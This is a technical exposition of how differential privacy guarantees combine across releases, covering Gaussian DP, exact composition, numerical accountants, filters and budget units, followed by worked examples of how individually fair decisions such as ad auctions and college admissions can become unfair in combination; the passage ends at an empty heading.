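*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes privacy in terms of the errors made by an attacker who sees the output and must decide whether Alice's record was in the data. The attacker can raise a false alarm by deciding that her record was there when it wasn't, or can miss it when it was. Each false-alarm rate has a lowest achievable miss rate, and these pairs form a trade-off curve. In the paper's framework, f-DP, a guarantee is a curve that the attacker's error rates cannot fall below.

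Gaussian DP uses the curve from a simple guessing problem. Someone draws one number, either from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 or from the same curve shifted by $\mu$ (mu), and the attacker must say which. An algorithm satisfies $\mu$-Gaussian DP if detecting Alice is at least as hard as this. Guarantees combine by the rule

$$\mu=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_k^2}.$$

The rule is exact for counts with Gaussian noise, where a standard deviation of $\sigma$ corresponds to $\mu=1/\sigma$. For other algorithms, Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem. When many releases each have a small epsilon, the worst-case trade-off curve approaches the Gaussian one with $\mu=\sqrt{\varepsilon_1^2+\dots+\varepsilon_k^2}$. The 100 releases therefore have a combined $\mu$ of about 1, which Dong and colleagues call "borderline private". They consider a $\mu$ of 0.5 reasonably private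 and a $\mu$ of 3 basically not private.

With a delta of one in a million, a $\mu$ of 1 converts to an epsilon of about 4.9, but this is an approximation, not a proven limit. The error in the trade-off curve shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of releases, and simulations by Dong and colleagues suggest it is about $0.1/k$ when $\mu=1$. For 100 releases the error is about 0.001, a thousand times delta. The Gaussian curve is therefore a good guide to everyday error rates but not to probabilities near one in a million.

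At ordinary false-alarm rates, a single pair of epsilon and delta can be very misleading. With a $\mu$ of 1, an attacker who accepts false alarms 5% of the time will detect Alice about 26% of the time. At the same false-alarm rate, an epsilon of 4.8 with a delta of one in a million would allow detection more than 99% of the time. Both guarantees hold for the 100 releases, but the second is much weaker. Dong and colleagues show that no single pair can fully describe the result of composition, and they warn against "premature summarization" partway through a calculation. An auditor who receives a vendor's loss distribution or trade-off curve can combine it with others more accurately than if the vendor had supplied a single epsilon.

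### The exact worst case

Kairouz and colleagues found the exact limit on the combined privacy loss of $k$ algorithms when the data holder knows only that they all satisfy the same epsilon and delta. When delta is zero, the worst case is randomised response. For any two neighbouring datasets, any algorithm's output can be reproduced by using randomised response with the same epsilon to answer "which of the two datasets is this?" and then processing the answer. Post-processing cannot weaken a privacy guarantee, so 100 such answers with an epsilon of 0.1 leak at least as much as any other 100 releases with that epsilon.

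The losses are now easy to count. Each answer is correct with probability $e^{0.1}/(1+e^{0.1})$, or 52.5%. A correct answer contributes a loss of 0.1 and a wrong one contributes −0.1, so $l$ correct answers give a total of $0.1\,(2l-100)$. For a total epsilon of $\varepsilon_g$, the required delta is

$$\delta=\frac{1}{(1+e^{\varepsilon})^k}\sum_{l}\binom{k}{l}\Big(e^{l\varepsilon}-e^{\varepsilon_g}e^{(k-l)\varepsilon}\Big),$$

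where the sum covers only those $l$ for which the bracket is positive. At $\varepsilon_g=4.8$ these are the cases with at least 75 correct answers, and the sum is about 0.8 in a million. A delta of exactly one in a million gives an epsilon of 4.77. No method can guarantee a lower figure from the 100 epsilons alone.

In practice, releases rarely all have the same epsilon. When the epsilons differ, it matters which answers are correct as well as how many, so the sum runs over every subset of the releases. For 100 different epsilons, that means $2^{100}$ terms, or about $10^{30}$. Murtagh and Vadhan (2016), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, prove that computing the exact total is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula. Computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method for either problem.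 Computing the exact total is still #P-complete even if all the deltas are zero and the epsilons add up to a small constant.

Murtagh and Vadhan also give an algorithm that approximates the answer as closely as the user wishes. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of releases. They built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish.

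The exact calculation is still manageable with only two different epsilons, because only the number of correct answers of each kind matters. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) gives a formula for this case, which could arise when a data holder tightens its rules partway through a project. The paper then uses the formula to combine algorithms that each satisfy two privacy limits at once.

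One of their examples is an algorithm that meets two privacy limits, an epsilon of 0.3 with a delta of zero and an epsilon of 0.15 with a delta of 0.02. Under their theorem, the worst algorithm within both limits gives a randomised response with an epsilon of 0.15 three times out of four and one with an epsilon of 0.3 otherwise, and the attacker can see which. Twenty such releases therefore contain, on average, 15 with an epsilon of 0.15 and five with an epsilon of 0.3. The second limit cuts the variance of the worst-case total loss by more than half compared with 20 releases at 0.3.

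Cadir and colleagues found that earlier bounds for such algorithms were close to the exact result for three releases but much looser for 20. The theorem covers two simultaneous limits, and they conjecture that a similar result holds for more than two.

### Numerical accountants

The hardness result applies to calculating the exact total from the epsilons alone. A data holder usually knows more than the epsilons, because it chose the noise, and can tolerate a tiny error. Numerical accountants, programs that calculate the total from privacy loss distributions, rely on both facts. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) describes an early one, and *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) extends the approach to releases with different guarantees.

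The program first needs a dominating pair, which is a pair of distributions at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs on any two neighbouring datasets. As Sarwate and colleagues note, the worst two datasets may change with the number of releases, so the program cannot simply use the two that are worst for a single release. From the dominating pair, the program calculates each release's loss distribution and rounds the losses to a grid. It then uses the fast Fourier transform (FFT) to convolve the distributions efficiently, and calculates delta from the formula given earlier.

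Rounding avoids the hardness result. A hundred different epsilons can produce about $10^{30}$ different totals, but a grid from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.001 has only 20,001 points. The program then tracks the total probability at each point instead of tracking every subset separately.

The remaining problem is that rounding errors build up. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, adjust each rounded distribution to keep its original average, so many of the errors cancel and their program can use a coarser grid. If the same algorithm runs $k$ times, the program's running time grows roughly with $\sqrt k$, compared with $k^{1.5}$ for the best earlier method. The program also reports upper and lower limits on the true epsilon, so a user can see how accurate the answer is.

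Gopi and colleagues tested their program on a method for training neural networks on private data, which adds noise at every step and may take between 1,000 and 300,000 steps. The program's upper and lower limits on epsilon nearly coincided. An accountant based on Rényi DP gave an epsilon well above them, and one based on the Gaussian approximation gave an epsilon well below them. The overestimate wastes accuracy, and the waste can be large. Gopi and colleagues estimate that reducing the calculated epsilon from 2 to 1 can allow four times as much training within the same privacy budget. The underestimate is worse for a certifier, who would certify more privacy than the system provides.

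For the 100 releases, an accountant given only the epsilons must use randomised response as its dominating pair, so it also gives 4.8. An accountant that takes the noise distribution into account can give a lower figure. If the data holder uses Gaussian noise with the same variance as the Laplace noise, the total loss follows a bell curve exactly, and Steinke's formula for that case gives an epsilon of about 3.3. However, no single release then has a finite epsilon with a delta of zero. The following table compares the methods at a total delta of one in a million, except for basic composition, where delta is zero.

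| Method | What it keeps about each release | What it discards | Total epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | The largest possible loss | How rarely that loss occurs | 10 |
| Advanced composition, standard formula | The largest loss and a limit on the average | The detailed shape of the distribution | 6.3 |
| Concentrated DP | One number, $\rho$, that limits large losses | Any way in which the losses are milder than a bell curve | 5.8, or 5.2 with the sharper conversion |
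| Gaussian DP | One number, $\mu$, for the attacker's trade-off curve | Departures from the Gaussian curve | About 4.9 (approximation) |
| Exact worst case | Epsilon and delta | The actual noise | 4.8 |
| Numerical accountant | The whole loss distribution of a dominating pair | Differences smaller than the grid | 4.8 from the epsilons alone; 3.3 with Gaussian noise |

Large official releases can also benefit from such precision. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) presents the full curve of epsilon and delta for a data file from the 2020 US census. Some of its privacy curves look almost identical but differ by much more than the numerical error. For smaller projects, a formula may be enough. Cadir and colleagues acknowledge that FFT methods can come as close to the true answer as desired, but they consider these methods harder to use and think they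 need more computation.

Numerical accountants also work for adaptive composition if the data holder bounds each step's loss distribution in advance. If the analyst may also choose these bounds during the interaction, convolving the distributions generally no longer gives a valid bound on the total loss, according to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026). The tightest known general bounds in that case come from concentrated DP and Gaussian DP.

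## Keeping to a privacy budget when queries are not known in advance

The composition formulas for many releases assume that the data holder fixes the number of releases, and the epsilon of each, before the first one goes out. A statistical office with a publication plan can do this, but a researcher exploring a dataset often cannot, because a surprising answer may lead her to ask more questions or to use a larger epsilon than she had planned to get a more precise count.

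*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) showed that privacy accounting depends on whether an analyst chooses only her queries as she goes, or also their number and epsilons. If she commits to exactly 100 counting queries, each with an epsilon of 0.1, the usual composition theorems apply even when she chooses each query in light of earlier answers. If she instead keeps asking until a noisy count exceeds some threshold, the number of queries depends on the answers, so nobody can state a total epsilon in advance. Stopping amounts to choosing an epsilon of zero for all later queries, so she is choosing epsilons as well as queries.

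Basic composition can be applied after an analyst stops, using the epsilons she spent, because the total loss is at most their sum however she chose them. Advanced composition can't be applied this way, because it relies on large total losses being rare after a fixed number of queries. The running loss behaves like a random walk, and an analyst who may stop at any moment can wait until it is unusually high.

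### Filters and odometers

Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter enforces a budget $(\varepsilon_g,\delta_g)$. Before each query, it uses the epsilons and deltas so far, including those of the proposed query, to either allow the query or end the session. The filter is valid if, whatever the analyst does, the loss exceeds $\varepsilon_g$ during the session with probability at most $\delta_g$. The whole session then satisfies $(\varepsilon_g,\delta_g)$-DP. A privacy odometer reports a running upper limit on the loss instead of enforcing a budget. It is valid if, with probability at least $1-\delta_g$, all its reports are correct.

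The simplest filter adds up the epsilons and the deltas and stops when either total would pass its limit. Rogers and colleagues also built a filter whose total grows with the square root of the number of queries, as in advanced composition, but with larger constants. To allow 100 queries, each with an epsilon of 0.1, at a total delta of one in a million, this filter needs an epsilon budget of about 8.7, compared with 6.3 when the analyst fixes everything in advance.

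Later filters removed this penalty for some accounting methods. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a filter may safely add up the $\rho$ of concentrated DP, or the $\mu^2$ of Gaussian DP, even if the analyst picks these values as she goes. The total of 5.8 that concentrated DP gives for the 100 queries therefore applies to her too.

Odometers are harder to build than filters. Rogers and colleagues consider an analyst who repeats randomised response with a tiny epsilon and stops as soon as the privacy loss is unusually high for the number of queries so far. A filter only has to enforce one fixed limit, but an odometer's limit rises during the session and has to hold whenever the analyst stops. The loss follows a random walk, so it has a new chance to exceed the limit after 10 queries, after 100 and after 1,000. They prove that any valid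 odometer must therefore replace the term $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the advanced composition formula with roughly $\ln((\ln n)/\delta)$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset.

The difference is small. For 10,000 people and a delta of one in a million, it raises the square-root term by about 8%, ignoring constant factors. Rogers and colleagues point out that the difference disappears when delta is far below $1/n$, as it should be in any serious use of DP.

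### Several analyses at the same time

Some private algorithms answer a series of questions and keep secret information from one question to the next. The sparse vector technique, for example, compares a stream of counts with a secretly perturbed threshold and reports which ones exceed it. An analyst who runs two such algorithms on the same data can switch between them, using an answer from one to choose her next question to the other. This is called concurrent composition, and it is harder to analyze than running one algorithm to the end before starting the next.

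Under the common forms of DP, an analyst can interleave queries to several interactive algorithms without using extra privacy budget. A given set of epsilons and deltas yields the same total as it would for algorithms that each return a single answer. Regehr and colleagues trace this to a proof that the interleaved session is a post-processing of ordinary composition.

Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, extended the result to analysts who also choose the privacy-loss parameters as they go. They proved that every valid filter or odometer for single-answer algorithms remains valid for interleaved ones, whether the data holder measures privacy loss by epsilon and delta, by trade-off curves or by Rényi DP with a fixed parameter. A data holder can therefore serve several research teams at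 once under one filter without adding extra noise for the interleaving.

### Why exact accounting can fail

Regehr and colleagues prove that what they call the natural filter is not safe in general. Before each query, this filter uses a numerical accountant to combine the exact loss distributions of all the queries so far with that of the proposed one, and it allows the query if the result stays within the budget. A data holder might use it to waste as little of the budget as possible.

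The proof depends on comparing how much two queries reveal. Query B is at least as revealing as query A if someone can produce A's output from B's by adding randomness, without going back to the data. Some pairs of queries cannot be compared this way.

For example, suppose query A uses Warner's randomised response to report whether Alice is in the data, giving the true answer 75% of the time. Query B gives the true answer with probability 3/8 and otherwise returns nothing. An attacker can guess correctly 75% of the time from A but only about 69% of the time from B, so nobody can produce A's output from B's. But B sometimes reveals the answer with certainty, which A never does, so nobody can produce B's output from A's.

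Suppose the budget is an epsilon of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ and a delta of 3/8, which is far too large for practical use but keeps the fractions simple. The delta required for a session is then the probability of the results that most strongly suggest Alice is in the data, calculated with her in it, minus three times their probability without her.

| Session | Most incriminating results | Probability with Alice | Probability without her | Delta needed |
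|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | "Yes" twice | 9/16 | 1/16 | 3/8 |
| A, then B | B reveals "yes" | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| A, then A after "yes" or B after "no" | "Yes" twice, or "no" and then B reveals "yes" | 21/32 | 1/16 | 15/32 |

The natural filter allows both A followed by A and A followed by B, because each sequence needs a delta of exactly 3/8. It therefore also lets an analyst choose the second query after seeing the first answer. If that answer is "yes", a second "yes" will take the evidence past the limit, so she asks A again. If it is "no", another A can at best cancel it, so she switches to B, which may still settle the question. Her session as a whole exceeds the budget, even though each path she could take is within it.

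To be safe, a filter would have to charge her for A combined with an imaginary query at least as revealing as both of her options. In the notation of Regehr and colleagues, where $\oplus$ combines two losses and $\sup$ stands for the least revealing query that covers both options, the natural filter checks

$$\sup\{A\oplus A,\;A\oplus B\}\preceq \text{budget},\quad\text{but safety requires}\quad A\oplus\sup\{A,B\}\preceq \text{budget}.$$

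If one option is at least as revealing as the other, the imaginary query is the more revealing option, and the conditions agree. An analyst then gains nothing by switching between the options.

Regehr and colleagues consider the set of all permitted queries and every combination of them. They prove that the natural filter is safe for every budget if any two members of this set are comparable, meaning that one is at least as revealing as the other, and that otherwise there is some budget an analyst can exceed. The second result excludes queries whose loss has only one possible finite value, which nobody uses in practice.

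Very few families of queries pass the test:

| Permitted queries | Budget | Is the natural filter safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts with Gaussian noise | Any | Yes |
| Queries with an epsilon of zero and any delta | Any | Yes |
| Randomised response with any epsilon, at most two queries | Any | Yes |
| Randomised response with any epsilon, three or more queries | Any | No, it fails for some budgets |
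| Queries with any epsilon and delta | An epsilon and a delta | No, it fails for some budgets |
| Any queries | A Gaussian DP limit $\mu$ | No, it fails for some budgets |

Randomised response shows why the theorem needs the combinations. Single queries are easy to rank by epsilon, but a single answer and a pair of answers can each be more revealing in a different respect. Suppose one answer is true 80% of the time and two others are each true 75% of the time. Guesses based on the single answer are right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for guesses based on the pair. But when the two answers agree, they multiply the odds in favour of that answer by 9, while the single answer can only multiply them by 4.

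### How badly it fails, and a safer design

The common version of the natural filter has a budget of one epsilon and one delta. For up to $k$ symmetric queries, meaning those for which Alice's presence is as hard to detect as her absence, Regehr and colleagues prove that the session still satisfies $(\chi(\varepsilon+1),\chi\delta)$-DP, where

$$\chi=O\big((\log k+\log(1+1/\varepsilon))\cdot\log(1/\delta)\big).$$

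The proof approximates each query by a mixture of randomised responses at about $\log k$ levels of strength and gives each level its own budget. The resulting bound rules out a collapse of privacy but is too loose to be much use to a certifier. For 100 queries, an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, the expression inside the $O$ is about 73, so even if the hidden constant were 1, the guaranteed epsilon would be about 146. Regehr and colleagues did not try to make $\chi$ small, and they leave open whether the growth with $k$ is unavoidable.

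They also describe a safe alternative, the residue filter, which tracks the remaining budget instead of the amount spent. After each query, it sets a new remaining budget that, combined with the query's loss, fits within the old one. In the example above, no valid remaining budget covers both A and B after the first query, so a residue filter must refuse at least one of them. The established filters for epsilon and for Gaussian DP are residue filters.

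A new version of the filter for Gaussian DP searches for the largest remaining $\mu$ that fits. With a limit of $\mu=1$, the older Gaussian filter permits 63 randomised responses with an epsilon of 0.1, and no method could permit more than 100, even if the analyst fixed them all in advance. When queries are small and the budget is large, the new filter comes close to that maximum and permits about 57% more queries than the old one. A certifier who finds exact accounting inside a filter should therefore check which rule updates the budget.

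### What information a filter may use

Most filters use only the privacy guarantees of the algorithms that the analyst runs. In *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) asked how much a filter could gain from having more information, or lose from having less. They compared filters that use only the rules set before the session, filters that also use the identity of each algorithm as it comes up, and filters that use the outputs as well.

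In one construction, each round has a one in 1,000 chance of selecting an algorithm that publishes the entire database. A filter that checks which algorithm is next can stop just before it. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$, this filter permits at least 631 releases on average, compared with at most 1.001 for a filter that uses only the rules for selecting algorithms. (The average leaves out the longest-running share $\delta$ of sessions, in which DP allows anything to happen.) In another construction, most outputs reveal nothing and a few carry some privacy loss. A filter that checks the outputs can stop after the first loss and permits at least 415 releases, compared with at most 1.54 for a filter that checks only the algorithms.

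Taylor and colleagues designed these examples to make the gaps large, so the examples do not indicate how much a typical data holder would gain. Using outputs to decide when to stop is also risky, because the stopping time may itself reveal information about the data. Taylor and colleagues prove that a filter that uses no randomness and relies only on the privacy loss so far and a full description of the releases still to come will either break the guarantee for some sequence of releases or refuse to start on a sequence that another filter could safely continue indefinitely. Randomizing the stopping decision can help a great deal, whichever information the filter uses.

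### The unit that a budget protects

Even a valid filter enforces a budget only for a particular unit. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) lists people, households, single events and "user-days" (everything one user does in a day) among the units that data holders protect. An epsilon of 1 for a person is a much stronger guarantee than an epsilon of 1 for one of that person's purchases.

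*Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) gives a general rule for converting epsilon between units. If a change to one large unit amounts to at most $k$ changes to small ones, the epsilon for the large unit is $k$ times the epsilon for the small unit. A shop that protects each purchase with an epsilon of 0.1 and keeps at most 30 purchases per customer therefore protects each customer with an epsilon of 3. If the shop sets no maximum, the conversion gives no finite epsilon for a customer.

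The choice of unit also affects parallel composition, a popular shortcut. When several queries each use a separate part of the data, the total epsilon is the largest of their epsilons instead of the sum. An office that publishes a noisy count for each district, with an epsilon of 0.1 per count, may report a total of 0.1, because adding or removing one resident affects only one district. But if neighbouring datasets differ in the contents of a record, the change may move a resident between districts and affect two counts.

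Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that the guarantee can then disappear. Under this second convention all neighbouring datasets have the same size, so an algorithm that publishes the exact number of records has an epsilon of zero. If the office runs that algorithm on each district separately, the exact district populations reveal the move with certainty, and no finite epsilon covers the result. The office can avoid this by proving each count's epsilon for changes to the whole dataset, including moves between districts. A move affects only two counts, so the total is then at most the sum of the two largest epsilons.

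### Resets and separate data holders

Services that collect data continuously often renew their privacy budget every day or month. Whether this is reasonable depends on the unit that the guarantee protects. Each new day brings new user-days, each with its own protection, but the users are mostly the same. If a service allows an epsilon of 1 per user per month, basic composition gives an epsilon of 12 for someone who stays a year. One practitioner told Nanayakkara and colleagues that under a user-day guarantee, the protection would "eventually become vacuous" against an attacker who watches the outputs over time. Resetting the budget on unchanged records is worse, because it ignores the earlier privacy losses on those same records.

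A filter also controls only the queries that pass through it. If two hospitals each enforce an epsilon of 1, a patient of both may face a total epsilon of 2, and neither filter will block the queries that lead to it. The composition theorem still bounds the total, but no single party has the list of releases needed to calculate it.

An auditor can sometimes do without that list if something limits how many databases can contain the same person. Hartmann, Bindschaedler and West (2022), in *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition*, imagine a government agency that scores every hospital in a country from a year's records of overnight patients. Standard composition counts one release per hospital. But a year has only 365 nights, so nobody can be an overnight patient in more than 365 hospitals. With 5,000 hospitals and an epsilon of 0.01 for each score, the limit on nights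 reduces the total under basic composition from 50 to 3.65. Parallel composition can also use this limit, but only by adding epsilons, while the framework of Hartmann and colleagues also works with advanced composition.

### Published budgets and a public registry

Two deployments show how hard it is to compare published epsilons. In June 2021 the US Census Bureau set a total epsilon of 19.61 for the 2020 census redistricting data, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing units. Apple's overview of its system gave an epsilon of 4 for statistics on emoji use, with at most one report per user per day.

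Apple's number is far lower, but it covers only one day. By basic composition, five daily reports add up to 20, and a year of them to 1,460. The census number covers one set of tables, and the Bureau must add the privacy loss from any others it publishes from the same records. People must also trust the Census Bureau with their exact answers, because it adds noise only when it publishes, whereas phones add noise before sending anything to Apple.

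Data holders describe such choices in different terms, across scattered papers and blog posts. Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan therefore proposed a public registry of DP deployments. Nanayakkara and colleagues built a prototype with 21 real deployments, including the census and Apple's emoji statistics, and watched 16 practitioners use it. Each entry can record the unit, the epsilon and delta, the method of composition and the time after which the budget resets. A public prototype incorporating much of this work appeared in September 2025, together with a proposal that NIST host the registry.

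The practitioners were enthusiastic, but they may have been more favourable than others would be, because most already knew DP well and the researchers had recruited them through professional contacts. They rarely judged an epsilon without looking at the unit. Two wanted to see every valid pair of epsilon and delta, because a single pair is a poor guide to the risk of an attack. Many treated a detailed entry as a sign of a good deployment, although the researchers had told them that the level of detail measured only openness.

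Several participants would use the registry to choose their own epsilon by looking at similar projects, or to persuade their company's lawyers that DP has precedents. Two saw a risk that a poor choice could spread merely because it was common. Others doubted that companies would contribute, because an entry takes time to write, exposes the company to criticism, and may attract a regulator or reveal that the company collects sensitive data. Participants also asked who would check the entries and update them when companies change their epsilons or close projects. Some suggested expert editors, on the model of Wikipedia.

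## Testing whether individually fair decisions stay fair in combination

An auditor can add up the epsilons of several private releases without seeing the releases themselves. Individual fairness has no such sum, because combining fair decisions can widen the gap between two people, narrow it or leave it unchanged. The auditor has to work out what happens to people in the whole system. The approach of Dwork and Ilvento amounts to four steps:

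1. Name the outcome that matters to the person, such as admission to at least one college.
2. Name the similarity metric for that outcome, which may differ from the metrics behind the separate decisions.
3. Calculate each person's probability of the outcome in the whole system, allowing for every random choice, tie-breaking rule and order of arrival.
4. Compare every pair of people. The system fails if any two probabilities differ by more than the metric allows.

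Choosing the outcome and the metric takes judgement. The rest of the test is arithmetic, but it requires facts about the whole system that the owner of a single component may not have.

### Two advertisers and one slot

Ruth and Carla are equally suited to a job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.8. A household-goods advertiser bids for Ruth with probability 0.6 and for Carla with probability 0.1. Its own metric allows this, because the two women differ as shoppers. The web page has one slot, the advertisers decide independently, and the household advertiser wins whenever both bid. Each woman therefore sees the job ad only if the job advertiser bids and the household advertiser does not:

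$$\text{Ruth: } 0.8\times(1-0.6)=0.32,\qquad \text{Carla: } 0.8\times(1-0.1)=0.72 .$$

The job metric puts the two women at distance zero, so it allows no difference, but the actual difference is 0.40. In general, if the job advertiser bids for both with probability $q$, and the household advertiser bids with probabilities $h_1$ and $h_2$, the difference is $q\,|h_1-h_2|$. As long as the job advertiser treats the two women alike, it can reduce the difference only by bidding less often for both.

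Dwork and Ilvento's first theorem extends this to almost any pair of tasks. They call a metric non-trivial if it places at least one pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. They prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, there are classifiers that are fair in isolation but violate fairness for at least one task when the tasks compete for a slot. This holds for any tie-breaking rule, including one that is random or varies from person to person.

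The order of the steps in the proof matters to a certifier. Dwork and Ilvento take the tie-breaking rule as given and then find classifiers that fail under it. A particular pair of classifiers may therefore fail under one rule and pass under another, as Ruth and Carla's case shows:

| If both advertisers bid | Job ad: Ruth, Carla | Gap (0 allowed) | Household ad: Ruth, Carla | Gap (0.5 allowed) |
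|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household ad wins | 0.32, 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Coin flip | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.36, 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Job ad wins | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0.12, 0.02 | 0.10 |

Giving every tie to the job ad works for these two women but fails for two users who are similar as shoppers but different as job candidates. If the household advertiser bids for each user with probability 0.5, and the job advertiser bids for them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, they see the household ad with probabilities 0.10 and 0.40. A large platform probably has pairs of users of both kinds.

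In a real auction, the bids break the tie between advertisers, so a tiny difference in bids can determine which ad a user sees. If the job advertiser bids \$1.00 for each of two users and the household advertiser bids \$1.01 for the first and \$0.99 for the second, only the second user sees the job ad. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, note that standard auctions lack the stability needed to prevent this, and they design auctions that have it.

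Sometimes the person herself chooses between two competing options. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a school that offers free breakfasts at the same hour as a class for a college entrance exam. Hungry students will probably choose to eat, so equally able students end up with unequal chances of attending the class. An employer that wanted to hire men for a technical post could also exploit competition between ads, by heavily advertising a single opening in team management to people whose résumés stress teamwork. If more women than men stress it, the management ad would keep many women from seeing the technical one.

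### Admission to at least one college

Dwork and Ilvento call a set of colleges OR-fair if any two students' chances of getting at least one offer differ by no more than the distance between those students under the metric that each college uses. They prove in their second theorem that for any non-trivial metric, some set of individually fair classifiers is not OR-fair, even if every classifier judges every person.

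Suppose every college accepts one student with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.2, and the metric permits a gap of 0.1. Each college uses the whole of the permitted gap but does not exceed it. If the colleges decide independently, the chances of at least one offer are as follows:

| Number of colleges | Stronger student | Weaker student | Gap (0.10 allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
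| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |

The proof of the theorem uses two identical colleges. If they accept the students with probabilities $p$ and $r$, the gap in the chance of at least one offer is

$$\big|(1-r)^2-(1-p)^2\big|=|p-r|\,(2-p-r).$$

The second factor is greater than 1 whenever $p+r$ is less than 1, which is common at selective colleges. Adding a second identical college then widens the gap between two students whose chances differ. With many colleges the gap shrinks again, because both students become almost certain of an offer. In this example it returns to the permitted range at nine colleges. An auditor who tested only ten applications would therefore pass a system that is unfair to students who apply to two to eight colleges.

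The gap between two similar people can grow over many decisions if one of them has no chance anywhere. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, considers two similar applicants, one rejected by every university and the other with a small chance of acceptance at each. If that chance is 5% and the metric permits a gap of 5 percentage points, each university's decisions are fair on their own. After 50 independent applications, the second applicant has a 92% chance of at least one offer, while the first still has none.

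Students also apply to different numbers of colleges, since applications take money and time. Two equally qualified students who each have a 0.3 chance of admission at every college should have equal prospects. But if one applies to two colleges and the other to ten, their chances of at least one offer are 0.51 and 0.97.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor tests. Dwork and Ilvento mention job seekers who use a second offer to negotiate their salary. If two applicants have chances of 0.3 and 0.2 of getting an offer from each of ten employers, their chances of at least one offer differ by 0.08, within the permitted 0.1. But their chances of at least two offers are 0.85 and 0.62, a difference of 0.23.

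### When adding another college is safe

Dwork and Ilvento also show that adding a college preserves OR-fairness if each applicant already has at least a one-half chance of an offer from the existing colleges, and the new college is fair and accepts each applicant with probability at least one half.

The proof is easiest to follow in terms of rejections. Let $a_u$ be the probability that all the existing colleges reject student $u$, and let $b_u$ be the probability that the new one does. For two students $u$ and $v$ at distance $d$, the gap in the chance of ending up with no offer is

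$$|a_ub_u-a_vb_v|=|a_u(b_u-b_v)+b_v(a_u-a_v)|\le \tfrac12 d+\tfrac12 d=d .$$

The inequality holds because $a_u$ and $b_v$ are at most one half, and because neither the new college nor the existing group separates the two students by more than $d$.

That last step needs the existing colleges to be OR-fair as a group. The proof assumes this, but the lemma as stated requires only that each existing college be fair by itself, which is not enough. The four colleges in the table together give the students chances of 0.76 and 0.59. A fifth college that accepts them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 meets every stated condition, yet the final chances are about 0.904 and 0.795, a gap of about 0.109. Mossé also omits the assumption when restating the lemma. A certifier who relies on the lemma should first check that the existing colleges are OR-fair as a group.

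An auditor can still use the condition for selective colleges by treating several of them as one classifier. If nine colleges each accept one student with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.2, the students' chances of getting into at least one are 0.96 and 0.87. This group is OR-fair for the two students and gives each more than a one-half chance. Adding another group like it, or a single fair college that accepts each student at least half the time, cannot raise the gap between their chances above 0.1.

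### Decisions that share a model

All these calculations multiply rejection probabilities, which is valid only if the decisions are independent. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, point out that if several firms share a model or training data, applying to all of them may give a person little more chance than applying to one. They describe a small group of qualified people missing by chance from the shared data. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random training sample of 1,000 people will include no members about 37% of the time. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, even if it is accurate for everyone else.

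Hiring data suggest that this dependence is substantial. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) tracks applicants across employers that use models from the vendor pymetrics. Some employers use the same model, so a rejection by one means a rejection by the others. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. The study estimates that applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

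*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulation where each firm ranks applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants get no interview, compared with about 0.3% if each firm chose independently at random. Some of those applicants may have weak résumés, so the difference is not necessarily all due to error.

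Dependence does not always violate individual fairness. If ten colleges copied one decision, the two students in the table would keep their original chances of 0.3 and 0.2. The gap would still be 0.1, which the metric permits. Both students would, however, be much worse off than with ten independent decisions.

The fairness test fails if dependence between the decisions affects some people more than others. Suppose two equally qualified students each have a 30% chance of admission at each of ten colleges. The colleges assess the first student separately. The second comes from a school they do not know, so they rely on a shared score and all ten make the same decision. The first student has a 97% chance of at least one offer, and the second has a 30% chance. Testing the colleges one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each gives both students the same chance of admission.

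### Needing two approvals

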